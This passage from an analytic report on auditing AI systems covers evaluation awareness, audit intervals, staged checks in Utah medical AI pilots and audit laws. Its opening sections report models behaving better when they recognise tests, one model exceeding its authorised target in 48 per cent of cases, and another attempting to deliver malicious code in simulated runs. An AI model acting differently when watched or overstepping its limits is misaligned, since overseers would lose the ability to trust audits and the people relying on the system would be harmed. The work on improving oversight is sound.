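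A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at a rate $f$ whenever it thinks the situation is real. The auditor will then observe

$$\text{observed failure rate} = (1-r)\,f.$$

If the model recognises 80 per cent of tests and the auditor sees failures in 2 per cent, the failure rate in real use could be 10 per cent. This calculation is correct only if the model passes every test it recognises and fails the others as often as it fails in real use. If the model recognises every test, the auditor will see no failures, however often it fails in real use. Real models are unlikely to fit these assumptions exactly, and nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises if its output doesn't show when it has recognised one.

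This makes perfect scores hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The improvement may be real, but six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It told readers to consider the findings on evaluation awareness. In the UK institute's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32 per cent of runs. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results can be correct, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's test might have expected a much lower figure from the institute's.

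Models may also behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. In August 2026 the non-profit AI lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

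Tests that resemble real work give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks its staff had given Codex, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence is more convincing than results from invented scenarios. But the tasks came from employees of an AI lab, and if the models could detect this, Transluce's finding suggests that they may have behaved more carefully than they would for other users.

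Chiodo argues that auditors need to observe models without the models detecting it. Steinhardt is not convinced by sampling random conversations, because it can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Each is right about what one method misses, so auditors should use real conversations to check their tests, not to replace them. At the benefits agency, caseworkers could mark 200 test answers and 200 real ones on the same topics without knowing which were which. If the real answers were clearly worse, the test questions might be too easy, or the chatbot might respond to them differently than to real questions. In either case, the agency should take its accuracy figure from the real conversations and use the tests to look for dangers that no applicant has met yet.

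## How often to repeat an audit

In many industries, internal auditors review high-risk areas once a year, moderate risks every one to two years and low risks every two to three. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) ask whether such intervals suit companies that build the most advanced AI. Those companies were releasing a major model roughly every 110 days, so an audit result from January could be three models out of date by December.

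Repeating the whole audit after every small update would be the opposite mistake, because the benefits agency could spend its entire budget confirming that minor changes had little effect.

### What the interval depends on

How often to repeat an audit depends first on how fast the thing being audited changes. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks and ways of prompting. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as logs and access controls, last longer, and findings about who may approve a launch last longest.

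Severe harm calls for more frequent audits, provided the harm can still be corrected. If the benefits chatbot wrongly tells a family they are ineligible, the agency can correct the mistake after finding it. But an audit next month would be too late to help a suicidal applicant whose message the chatbot mishandled.

How often to repeat an audit should depend partly on how many people use the system, because a fault in a chatbot with 4,000 users a day does about ten times as much damage as the same fault in one with 400.

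Auditors should also repeat an audit sooner if its result is uncertain. The confidence interval for the benefits chatbot's accuracy started at 90.5 per cent, so even a small decline could take its accuracy below the 90 per cent criterion. A score of 98 per cent would have left more room for decline. But if a result is too uncertain to tell a pass from a fail, the auditor should ask more questions straight away rather than wait for the next audit.

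Some audits are also better than others at catching faults. An audit that misses half the faults leaves that half in place until at least the next audit.

An audit requires a fee for the auditor and time from everyone who has to answer questions and find documents. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that thorough testing needs computing, time and infrastructure, which can limit how much testing anyone does, and that weakens the evidence.

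Finally, the length of an audit limits how often it can be repeated. A sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 80 to 100 days for each audit. These are probably days of staff time, since each audit has to fit into a quarter. An audit that takes two months can't sensibly be repeated every month. Its results are also two months old when published, so the period of validity should start from the date of the tests, not the report.

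### A simple formula

Suppose harmful changes arrive at a rate of $L$ per day, each costs $h$ per day until somebody finds it, and an audit costs $c$. If the agency audits every $T$ days, it spends $c/T$ per day on audits. A change is equally likely to arrive on any day between two audits, so it goes unnoticed for $T/2$ days on average. The total cost per day is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{LhT}{2}.$$

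Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative, $-c/T^2 + Lh/2$, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{Lh}}.$$

In an example with invented figures, an audit of the benefits chatbot costs $50,000 and two harmful changes occur each year. The chatbot serves 400 people a day, a harmful change gives 5 per cent of them a wrong answer, and each wrong answer does $100 of damage, so $h$ is $2,000 a day. Then $L$ is 2/365 and $T$ is about 96 days.

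| Days between audits | Audits, per year | Undetected harm, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $608,000 | $60,000 | $668,000 |
| 48 | $380,000 | $96,000 | $476,000 |
| 96 | $190,000 | $192,000 | $382,000 |
| 192 | $95,000 | $384,000 | $479,000 |
| 365 | $50,000 | $730,000 | $780,000 |

At the best interval, the agency loses as much to undetected harm as it spends on audits, so it can compare the two amounts to check its choice of interval. Its figures don't need to be very precise. Because of the square root, an estimate of $h$ that is four times too high only halves the interval, and auditing twice as often as necessary raises the total cost by about a quarter.

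If monitoring immediately catches 80 per cent of harmful changes, audits only have to find the rest, which occur 0.4 times a year. The interval between audits then rises to about 214 days, and the total cost falls to about $171,000. Monitoring would therefore be worth up to $211,000 a year to the agency, far more than the cost of the automated checks in "How auditors detect that a system has changed". However, somebody still has to find out whether each detected change does harm.

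Now suppose there is no monitoring and each audit has only a chance $q$ of catching a given fault. The average fault then survives $1/q - 1$ further intervals after the first audit that could have caught it, and the best interval becomes

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{Lh}\cdot\frac{q}{2-q}}.$$

If $q$ is one half, $T$ falls to about 55 days and the total cost rises to about $662,000 a year. An audit that caught every fault would be worth up to $150,000, three times the price of the weaker audit. An agency with a weak audit should therefore consider buying a better one before it runs the weak one more often.

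### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that harmful changes arrive at random and at a steady rate. In practice, a provider often announces when it will replace a model, and the risk of a harmful change is far higher on that day than on other days. An audit done a week before the replacement is mostly wasted.

The agency also has to guess $L$. A year with no detected harmful change does not by itself justify long intervals. By the same reasoning as for tests without failures, it is compatible with a true rate of up to three harmful changes a year, and at three a year the best interval would be 78 days. Harmful changes may also have occurred during the year without anyone detecting them.

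Another assumption is that the harm stops when the audit finds it. The agency can't repair the provider's model, but it can revise its own instructions, switch to another model or turn the chatbot off. If that takes 30 days, two changes a year cost an extra $120,000, no matter how often the agency audits. Preparing a fallback would be a better use of money than more audits.

The calculation for imperfect audits also assumes that each new audit has another chance of finding a fault that earlier audits missed. But a test with no questions about rent will miss a fault in the answers about rent however often the auditor repeats it, so the auditor needs different questions rather than a shorter interval between audits.

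Records can also be deleted between audits. In an illustrative audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes important conversation data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigates an incident. An agency that audits every 96 days but keeps transcripts for only 30 may learn that something went wrong after it has deleted the transcripts needed to explain it.

The formula fails most seriously when harm is irreversible. Suppose a change makes the chatbot so bad at handling crises that one in every 100,000 users dies. With 400 users a day, audits every 96 days and two such changes a year, about one person would die every two and a half years. Weekly audits would cut this to about one death in 36 years, but would cost $2.6 million a year. The formula can't account for these deaths unless somebody puts a price on them, and even then it compares only audit intervals. The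 agency would do better to test each change before it goes live and monitor messages for signs of crisis ("Testing for serious harm to users and others").

Some harm also happens all at once. If a faulty update publishes every applicant's file, the damage is the same whether the next audit comes in a week or a year.

### Calendar audits, triggered audits and continuous monitoring

An organisation can audit on fixed dates, after particular events, or continuously through automated checks. Gomez and colleagues compare four versions of these approaches for an AI company's internal audit team.

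| Approach | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Governance and stable technical controls | Findings can lose relevance months before the next audit |
| Every three or six months | The highest-risk areas, or follow-up after a serious incident | Heavy demands on staff, and rare even in high-risk industries |
| Unscheduled review, in 6 to 8 weeks | A sudden risk that the audit plan did not foresee | Less certain conclusions, and more work for staff already handling an incident |
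| Continuous auditing | Logs, access controls and other signals that software can check | Expensive to build, and somebody has to check the checking software |

When audits follow a fixed schedule, staff can prepare for them and nobody has to argue about whether one is due. Scheduled audits can also find problems that didn't set off an alarm. Quarterly audits are useful after an incident because they show whether the repair holds through the next few updates.

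The audit plan needs to be reviewed more often than the audits need to be repeated. Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. A review takes few resources, mainly the chief auditor's time. Gomez and colleagues use cyberattacks to show why frequent reviews are needed. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing attacks that used its model, but by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors following a plan written that summer could have examined the wrong risks.

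Facchini, whose investment audit went out of date within a year, argues that audits should be repeated when the model changes, not on fixed dates. An organisation should treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint (a code that identifies the set-up behind a response) as a reason to audit, not as a matter for the IT department. Facchini puts the burden of proof on anyone who says an old result still holds.

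The argument is strong for announced changes, but providers don't date most of the changes they make in how they serve a model, so an organisation that waits for an announcement will miss them. The notice given for an announced change may also be too short for an audit. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which just fits into the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises but not into Together AI's two to three weeks. The benefits agency can gain some time by auditing a likely replacement before the provider retires the current model.

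Continuous monitoring detects changes soonest, but only in things that people know how to measure automatically. For example, it can show that answers have become shorter, but it is unlikely to show whether the provider's staff feel able to stop a launch.

Brundage and colleagues therefore combine all three and match each to the speed of what it checks:

- Once or twice a year, auditors examine governance, safety culture, security and the company's readiness for incidents in depth.
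- After a training run, a release or an incident, they check whether the safeguards worked and the decisions were sound.
- Automated monitoring continuously follows the model's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it, and raises an alert when something departs from what the auditors approved.

A lead auditor combines the evidence from all of these. When deciding how often to repeat an audit, Brundage and colleagues would also consider risk and uncertainty, not only how fast each element changes. Even the "slow" elements can change quickly. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. Growth like that can bring new departments and reporting lines within months, so a reorganisation should also count as an event that triggers a review, even if the next governance review is six months away.

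### Certificates that expire

Readers can't tell from an audit report on a website whether its conclusion still holds. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lose their validity either on a set date or when the facts behind them change. They call the second kind "live certification". The certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. When one of these changes materially, the certificate is no longer fully valid until an auditor has reviewed the change.

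Organisations with an information security certificate must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation company must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI systems may change far more often than products in those industries, and the effects of those changes can be subtle or gradual.

Brundage and colleagues also imagine that a body overseeing auditors would run a public website showing each company's current policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. A deployer could then check whether the provider's last audit was still valid.

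Live certification depends on someone reporting changes to the system. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, but a company that risks losing its certificate has a reason to describe a change as minor. Automated monitoring would help, as would a fixed expiry date in case a change goes unreported. A certificate for the benefits chatbot could be valid for 200 days, or until the agency changes the model, the instructions or the manual, whichever comes first.

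### Which changes should trigger an audit

Most triggers don't justify a full audit immediately. A short test often shows whether a bigger one is necessary.

| Trigger | Who is likely to notice | A sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| The provider announces a new model, a redirect or a retirement | Anyone who reads the provider's notices | Audit the replacement before switching |
| A change detector raises an alarm | The auditor or the deployer | Repeat the fixed questions and compare the answers one by one |
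| The deployer changes its instructions, documents or tools | The deployer | Test the affected topics before the change goes live |
| A serious incident or a run of similar complaints | Staff, users or the press | Limit the harm, then review the cause |
| The users or their questions change | The deployer, from its own records | Recalculate the results with the new shares and test new topics |
| Somebody publishes a new kind of attack | Security researchers | Try the attack on the system |
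| A model turns out to be more capable than expected | The provider | Repeat the tests for dangerous abilities |
| A launch goes ahead without the required approval | The provider's staff | Review who made the decision and why |

The short test should include new measurements as well as the old ones. Facchini cites a 2021 study of ride-sharing by Mejia and Parker. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a passenger's request, the researchers no longer found discrimination at the request stage, but they found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted. An auditor who repeated only the original test would have reported that the discrimination had ended.

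Nobody has settled how large a change must be to count as *material*, meaning that it requires a new audit. Financial auditors use thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing has no agreed equivalent. They also warn auditors against overreacting to every change.

Deciding when to repeat an audit is difficult partly because the same change can matter for one claim and not for another. The provider documents that Facchini analysed include a notice from Anthropic that it had redeployed its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same parameters but a new safety filter. An earlier audit of the model without any filters could still have been valid after this change, but an audit of which requests the product refused would have needed repeating.

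A deployer can define a material change as any change that could turn a pass into a fail, so the threshold depends on the last result. The benefits chatbot scored three points above its criterion, so a three-point drop would certainly be material, and a smaller one might be, given the uncertainty in the score. Retesting with the agency's 600 private questions would usually reveal a three-point drop. The deployer also has to apply the definition to each group separately, as well as to the average.

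Small changes can also add up. Five updates that each lowered accuracy by 0.8 points would take the chatbot from 93 to 89 per cent, although none of them looked important. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the audit, not with the previous version.

### Looser checks as evidence accumulates

The interval between audits can change over time. Utah is trying out a schedule that begins with very strict checks and relaxes them in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health started a pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a visit to a doctor. The table shows the company's plan, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

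| Patients | Check | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | At least 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | At least 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | The rest of the pilot |

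Nolla can move to the next stage only when the AI has agreed with the physicians at least 95 per cent of the time, there have been no serious adverse events, and the state has approved the move in writing, however much time has passed. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

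The order makes sense. While little is known about how the system performs with real patients, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it does harm. Once there is more evidence, a later check costs less and delays nobody. The last stage combines a monthly sample with checks triggered by side effects and escalations.

The evidence at each stage is still thin. If the AI and the physicians agree on 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. Even if none of those 100 patients has an adverse event, that is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone, because physicians will have stopped prescriptions they thought dangerous. And if 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be 1 in 167. That may be acceptable for mild acne and creams, but probably not for stronger drugs.

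Physicians' agreement with the AI can also be misleading if they approve its suggestions out of habit. Having two physicians review each case independently reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since both see the same suggestion. The company could measure how often this happens by planting a few wrong prescriptions among the real ones during the first stage, when none can reach a patient without approval.

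In the last stage, a fault that affects a single prescription has only a 10 per cent chance of being in the sample. If the fault recurs, the chance that a physician sees at least one faulty prescription reaches 90 per cent after 22 of them.

Other pilots in Utah follow the same pattern with different numbers. Legion Health's AI, for example, renews prescriptions for psychiatric patients. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, physicians review its first 250 renewals before they are issued and have to agree with more than 98 per cent of them, then review the next 1,000 afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases, which is stricter than the five in 100 that Nolla's rule allows, and a stricter rule is reasonable when a mistake could do more harm.

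Staged checks do not satisfy everyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes an earlier pilot in which an AI handles routine prescription renewals. The plan is to move from full review to a 10 per cent sample. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in April Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

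Loosening the checks works best for a narrow system that stays the same. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may provide only the services in its approved proposal, and every party must sign any amendment to the proposal. A general-purpose system has no such limits, so five hundred good answers about office hours don't justify ending checks on its answers about immigrants' eligibility.

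The benefits agency could still apply the idea one topic at a time. Caseworkers could approve the first 100 answers about immigrants' eligibility before applicants see them, and check only a sample of the answers about office hours. If the provider replaced the model, the agency should go back to strict checks, because its evidence would be about the old model.

### Too many audits or too few

An organisation that audits too rarely can believe for months that it has a risk under control when it doesn't. That can be worse than no audit, because people who trust an old result may stop looking for problems themselves.

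Auditing too often does less obvious damage. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue". Each audit brings interviews, document requests and lists of things to fix, and much of this work falls on the same safety staff and engineers who should be preventing the next failure. Brundage and colleagues fear that rigid requirements could turn auditing into box-ticking.

Auditing more often can also make each audit less precise. Suppose the agency can pay caseworkers to mark 2,400 answers a year. A single audit using all 2,400 would measure an accuracy of 93 per cent with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. Twelve monthly audits of 200 answers each would have a margin of 3.5 points, so the agency could not reliably detect a three-point drop in any one month. Twelve audits would also produce more false alarms in total than one. The agency would do better to run cheap automated checks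 continuously and save most of the marking for one or two thorough audits a year and for changes that look serious.

In the formula, auditing twice as often as necessary costs as much as auditing half as often as necessary. But the agency pays for the audits, while applicants bear most of the harm from undetected faults. An agency that counted only a tenth of that harm would calculate an interval of about 300 days instead of 96, and would consider that schedule reasonable. This is a good reason to let someone other than the agency set the maximum interval between audits.

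## What laws and standards require

Several laws set a maximum interval between audits, usually a year, but few require a new audit when the underlying model changes. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026. Some of these checks are independent audits, while others are companies' reviews of themselves.

| Rule and status | Who is checked, and for what | By whom | How often | What triggers a new check | What follows a failure |
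|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (in force) | Hiring and promotion tools, for gaps by sex, race and ethnicity | Independent auditor | Yearly | Nothing specified | Bad result: no required step. No valid audit: up to $1,500 a day |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring) | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Mostly the provider itself | Continuous monitoring | A "substantial modification" | Correction or withdrawal; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
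| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary, in use) | Providers of the most advanced models, for large-scale risks | The provider, often with outside evaluators | Every 6 months for the most capable models | Anything that seriously undermines the last risk assessment | Fines under the AI Act if the provider breaks the Act itself |
| EU Digital Services Act (in force) | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Independent auditor | Yearly | A major new feature needs a risk assessment, not an audit | A plan of fixes within a month; fines up to 6% of turnover |
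| California, SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developers, for catastrophic risk | The developer itself | Yearly review of its safety framework | A new or substantially modified model needs a new report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (enacted 2026) | Frontier developers, for catastrophic risk | Independent third party | Yearly | A new or modified model needs a new report, not an audit | Publication duties for audit results |
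| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies, for their controls on frontier models | Outside auditor | Not set | Not set | A board committee should see that problems are fixed |

### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but need not do so for age or disability.

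The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit. An employer that uses AI to search a résumé bank for people to invite to apply also needs no audit, because those people have not yet applied.

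This law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. The city's rules include a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, against 75 per cent of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The ratio is very uncertain because the example includes 12 Asian women, but even if it were certain, the employer would only have to publish it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figures could help a rejected applicant bring a claim.

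The audit normally has to use historical data, which are records of how the tool has treated real candidates. This rule is sensible for a stable tool, since real applicants differ from invented ones, but it works badly when the model changes. If a provider replaces the model in November and the auditor examines the calendar year's decisions in January, ten of the twelve months of data come from the old model. The city does not specify which period the data must cover, although the published summary has to explain the source of the data.

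Employers can also pool their data. An employer may rely on an audit based largely on other companies' applicants, provided it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The other companies' jobs need not be similar to its own. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but a tool that treats women fairly when screening nurses may not do so when screening engineers.

The penalty for using a tool without a valid audit is up to $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could lead to penalties of up to $546,500 if the violations were detected.

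### Who reads the audits

For the first two years, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection noticed very little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called its enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings:

- When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.
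- The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential ones.
- The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The second finding is the most worrying for anyone who relies on published audits. The documents were public, and a careful reader could have found the likely problems in them.

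Metaxa and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could locate between July 2023 and early November 2024, and describe extensive difficulties in identifying and archiving them. Employers post the summaries on their own websites and may remove them six months after they last use the tool. Many employers may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools, so the low number doesn't prove that most of them broke it. Outsiders can seldom check those decisions.

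The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and seeing their tools demonstrated. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, under a new commissioner with more money and staff. That makes better enforcement of Local Law 144 plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has started to read the bias audits more carefully.

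### The European Union's three sets of rules

The AI Act classes hiring and decisions about eligibility for public benefits as high-risk uses. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, but sets no fixed date for an audit. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, the check a provider must complete before selling a system. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does this check itself.

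A change that the provider planned and covered in its first assessment does not count as substantial. This exception avoids repeating the paperwork after each small update. It could also become a loophole if a provider described future model replacements vaguely and then treated each one as planned. Nobody knows yet how authorities will handle this, because the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits.

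The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply. A provider of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. The code's safety chapter combines a calendar with triggers:

- The provider reviews its overall safety framework at least every 12 months.
- It updates its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.
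- It updates the report sooner if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident.
- If the provider changes the model deliberately, it finishes the update before customers get the new version.

The last rule addresses the problem of outdated audits better than anything else in these texts, because it requires a new assessment before the change. But it applies only to changes that affect large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a provider could make a model much worse at judging Spanish-language résumés without having to update anything. The provider also writes the report. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets a company choose who checks its risk management, as long as the results go to its board or an equivalent body. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has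 to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms, contains the requirement closest to a conventional audit. Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company must explain within a month how it will fix the problems or why it won't.

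No stand-alone chatbot has yet had to complete one of these audits. The duty begins only after the European Commission designates a service, and by the end of 2025 it had not designated any stand-alone chatbot. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million. After designation, a company has four months before the rules apply and another year to complete its first audit, so even a chatbot designated in January 2026 would have until May 2027.

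A model can fall under the yearly audit when it is built into a designated platform such as a social network, even if it is not covered when offered on its own website. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform.

### Frontier laws in American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury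 is imminent.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it may lawfully report that it used none. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's general approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed, so SB 53 first makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. They also say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. I think this need limits their defense of the approach, since evidence that companies select and describe themselves is a weak basis for the next law.

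Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. The law dates from 2026, so there is no record yet of how well such audits work.

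Two other states are working on the supply of auditors. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for auditing organisations. The state's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. A register would address a gap in New York City, where nobody approves the auditors.

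### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its frontier models, an internal team checks that they work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

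The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
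| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

An audit needs a standard to check against, so it is odd that the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so a company could set a low one and pass. The only deadline for the outside audit is for hiring the auditor and, as Stan notes, there is no date by which the auditors must finish.

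The published terms also don't specify which models an auditor examines, how much access it gets, whether it tests the models or only reads documents about them, or whether anyone outside the company sees the results. They set no date for a second audit and don't require one for a new model. A company could keep every promise on the list with a single audit of one model in 2027. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not among the six.

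The accord could still matter because it gives six of the largest developers an internal team and an outside auditor at about the same time, and its text acknowledges that the measures may later become law. If they do, Illinois's rules would be an obvious source for the interval that the accord does not specify.

### Discrimination, severe harm and the user

Local Law 144 is the only rule in the table that requires an independent auditor to measure discrimination by a particular tool. Starting at the end of 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess many risks, including risks to equal treatment, but it does not require them to calculate a gap between groups.

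Severe harm gets far more attention and is the main subject of SB 53, the Illinois law, the accord and the EU code. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that handled suicidal users badly could cause more than 50 deaths over a year without meeting this definition, because each death would be a separate incident.

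The rules give the least protection to the person using the system. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to consider minors and users' mental health. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, though mainly when it is aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report to the state every year, but it does not require an audit. No rule in the table calls for the kind of test described in "Testing what people do with the system", in which an auditor checks whether people understood an answer or noticed a mistake.

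These rules leave large gaps. For example, none of them requires anyone to check whether the benefits chatbot in Indiana gives correct answers to benefits applicants who write in Spanish. The chatbot does not screen job applicants, is not used in Europe and is not a frontier model, though its provider may have to publish reports on catastrophic risk.

### Who must act when the provider changes the model

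Suppose an employer in New York City has its hiring tool audited on 1 February, and the provider replaces the model inside it on 1 March. The employer can keep citing the audit for another eleven months. The city holds employers responsible, not the vendors that sell them the tools. A tool with a new model is arguably a different tool that needs its own audit before use, but the city's rules don't mention model changes. The published summary wouldn't reveal the change, since it gives the date the employer began using the tool but no model version.

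Under the AI Act, the duty will fall mainly on the company that sells the hiring tool. If the new model amounts to a substantial modification, the seller has to repeat the conformity assessment. The employer has to monitor the tool and report risks to the seller. An employer that built its own tool on another company's model counts as the provider and takes on the seller's duties as well. The company that made the model already has to keep its technical documentation up to date and share it with companies that build on the model, but the Act sets no minimum notice before a change.

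Facchini connects this to what political theorists call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome when several parties contribute to it. An employer that rents a model cannot monitor or change it very well, yet most proposals for continuous auditing assume that the organisation monitoring a system can also change it.

Until the law assigns this duty, a deployer has to rely on its contract. The benefits agency could ask its supplier for 60 days' notice of any new model, access to it during that time, and the right to keep using the old one until the agency has repeated its tests. A small agency may not have the bargaining power to get all three. A law that gave every customer the right to notice would help such an agency more than a second yearly audit.

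### The case against more frequent audits

Cost is the most obvious objection to requiring audits more often. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of company governance, and rate model audits as the most expensive. These audits need scarce specialists and repeated testing, and they can delay a release. They also go out of date fastest, so a law that simply shortened the interval between audits would multiply the most expensive part of the work.

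An audit does not have to be repeated in full whenever the model changes. The governance audit can stay yearly, with a short, fixed test after each change. Gomez and colleagues add that many frontier developers already let outside evaluators test models before release, which lowers the extra cost of regular testing. This argument applies less well to small deployers, who have no such arrangements.

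The second objection is that frequent audits become a formality, and New York's experience supports it. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems by reading 32 audits more carefully than the city's department had. If the city had required four audits a year instead of one, the department would have had four times as many documents to review and could have missed more problems. The city would probably gain more from carefully checking a random sample of existing audits than from ordering new ones.

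The shortage of auditors described in "Who audits, and what they are allowed to see" is a third objection. A compulsory register like California's could make the shortage worse at first by excluding people who have not yet qualified. The shortage matters much less for bias audits of hiring tools, because anyone with sound statistical training can compare selection rates. Lawmakers could therefore require more frequent checks on discrimination now, and more frequent audits of catastrophic risk once there are more specialists.

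These objections are strong against more frequent scheduled audits but weaker against audits triggered by a specific event. New York could keep its yearly audit and also require an employer to repeat the same calculation on test data whenever the model behind its tool changes. The city's rules already allow test data when there are too few real decisions to analyse, as is the case on the day a new model arrives. This would work only if vendors were also required to tell employers when the model changes.
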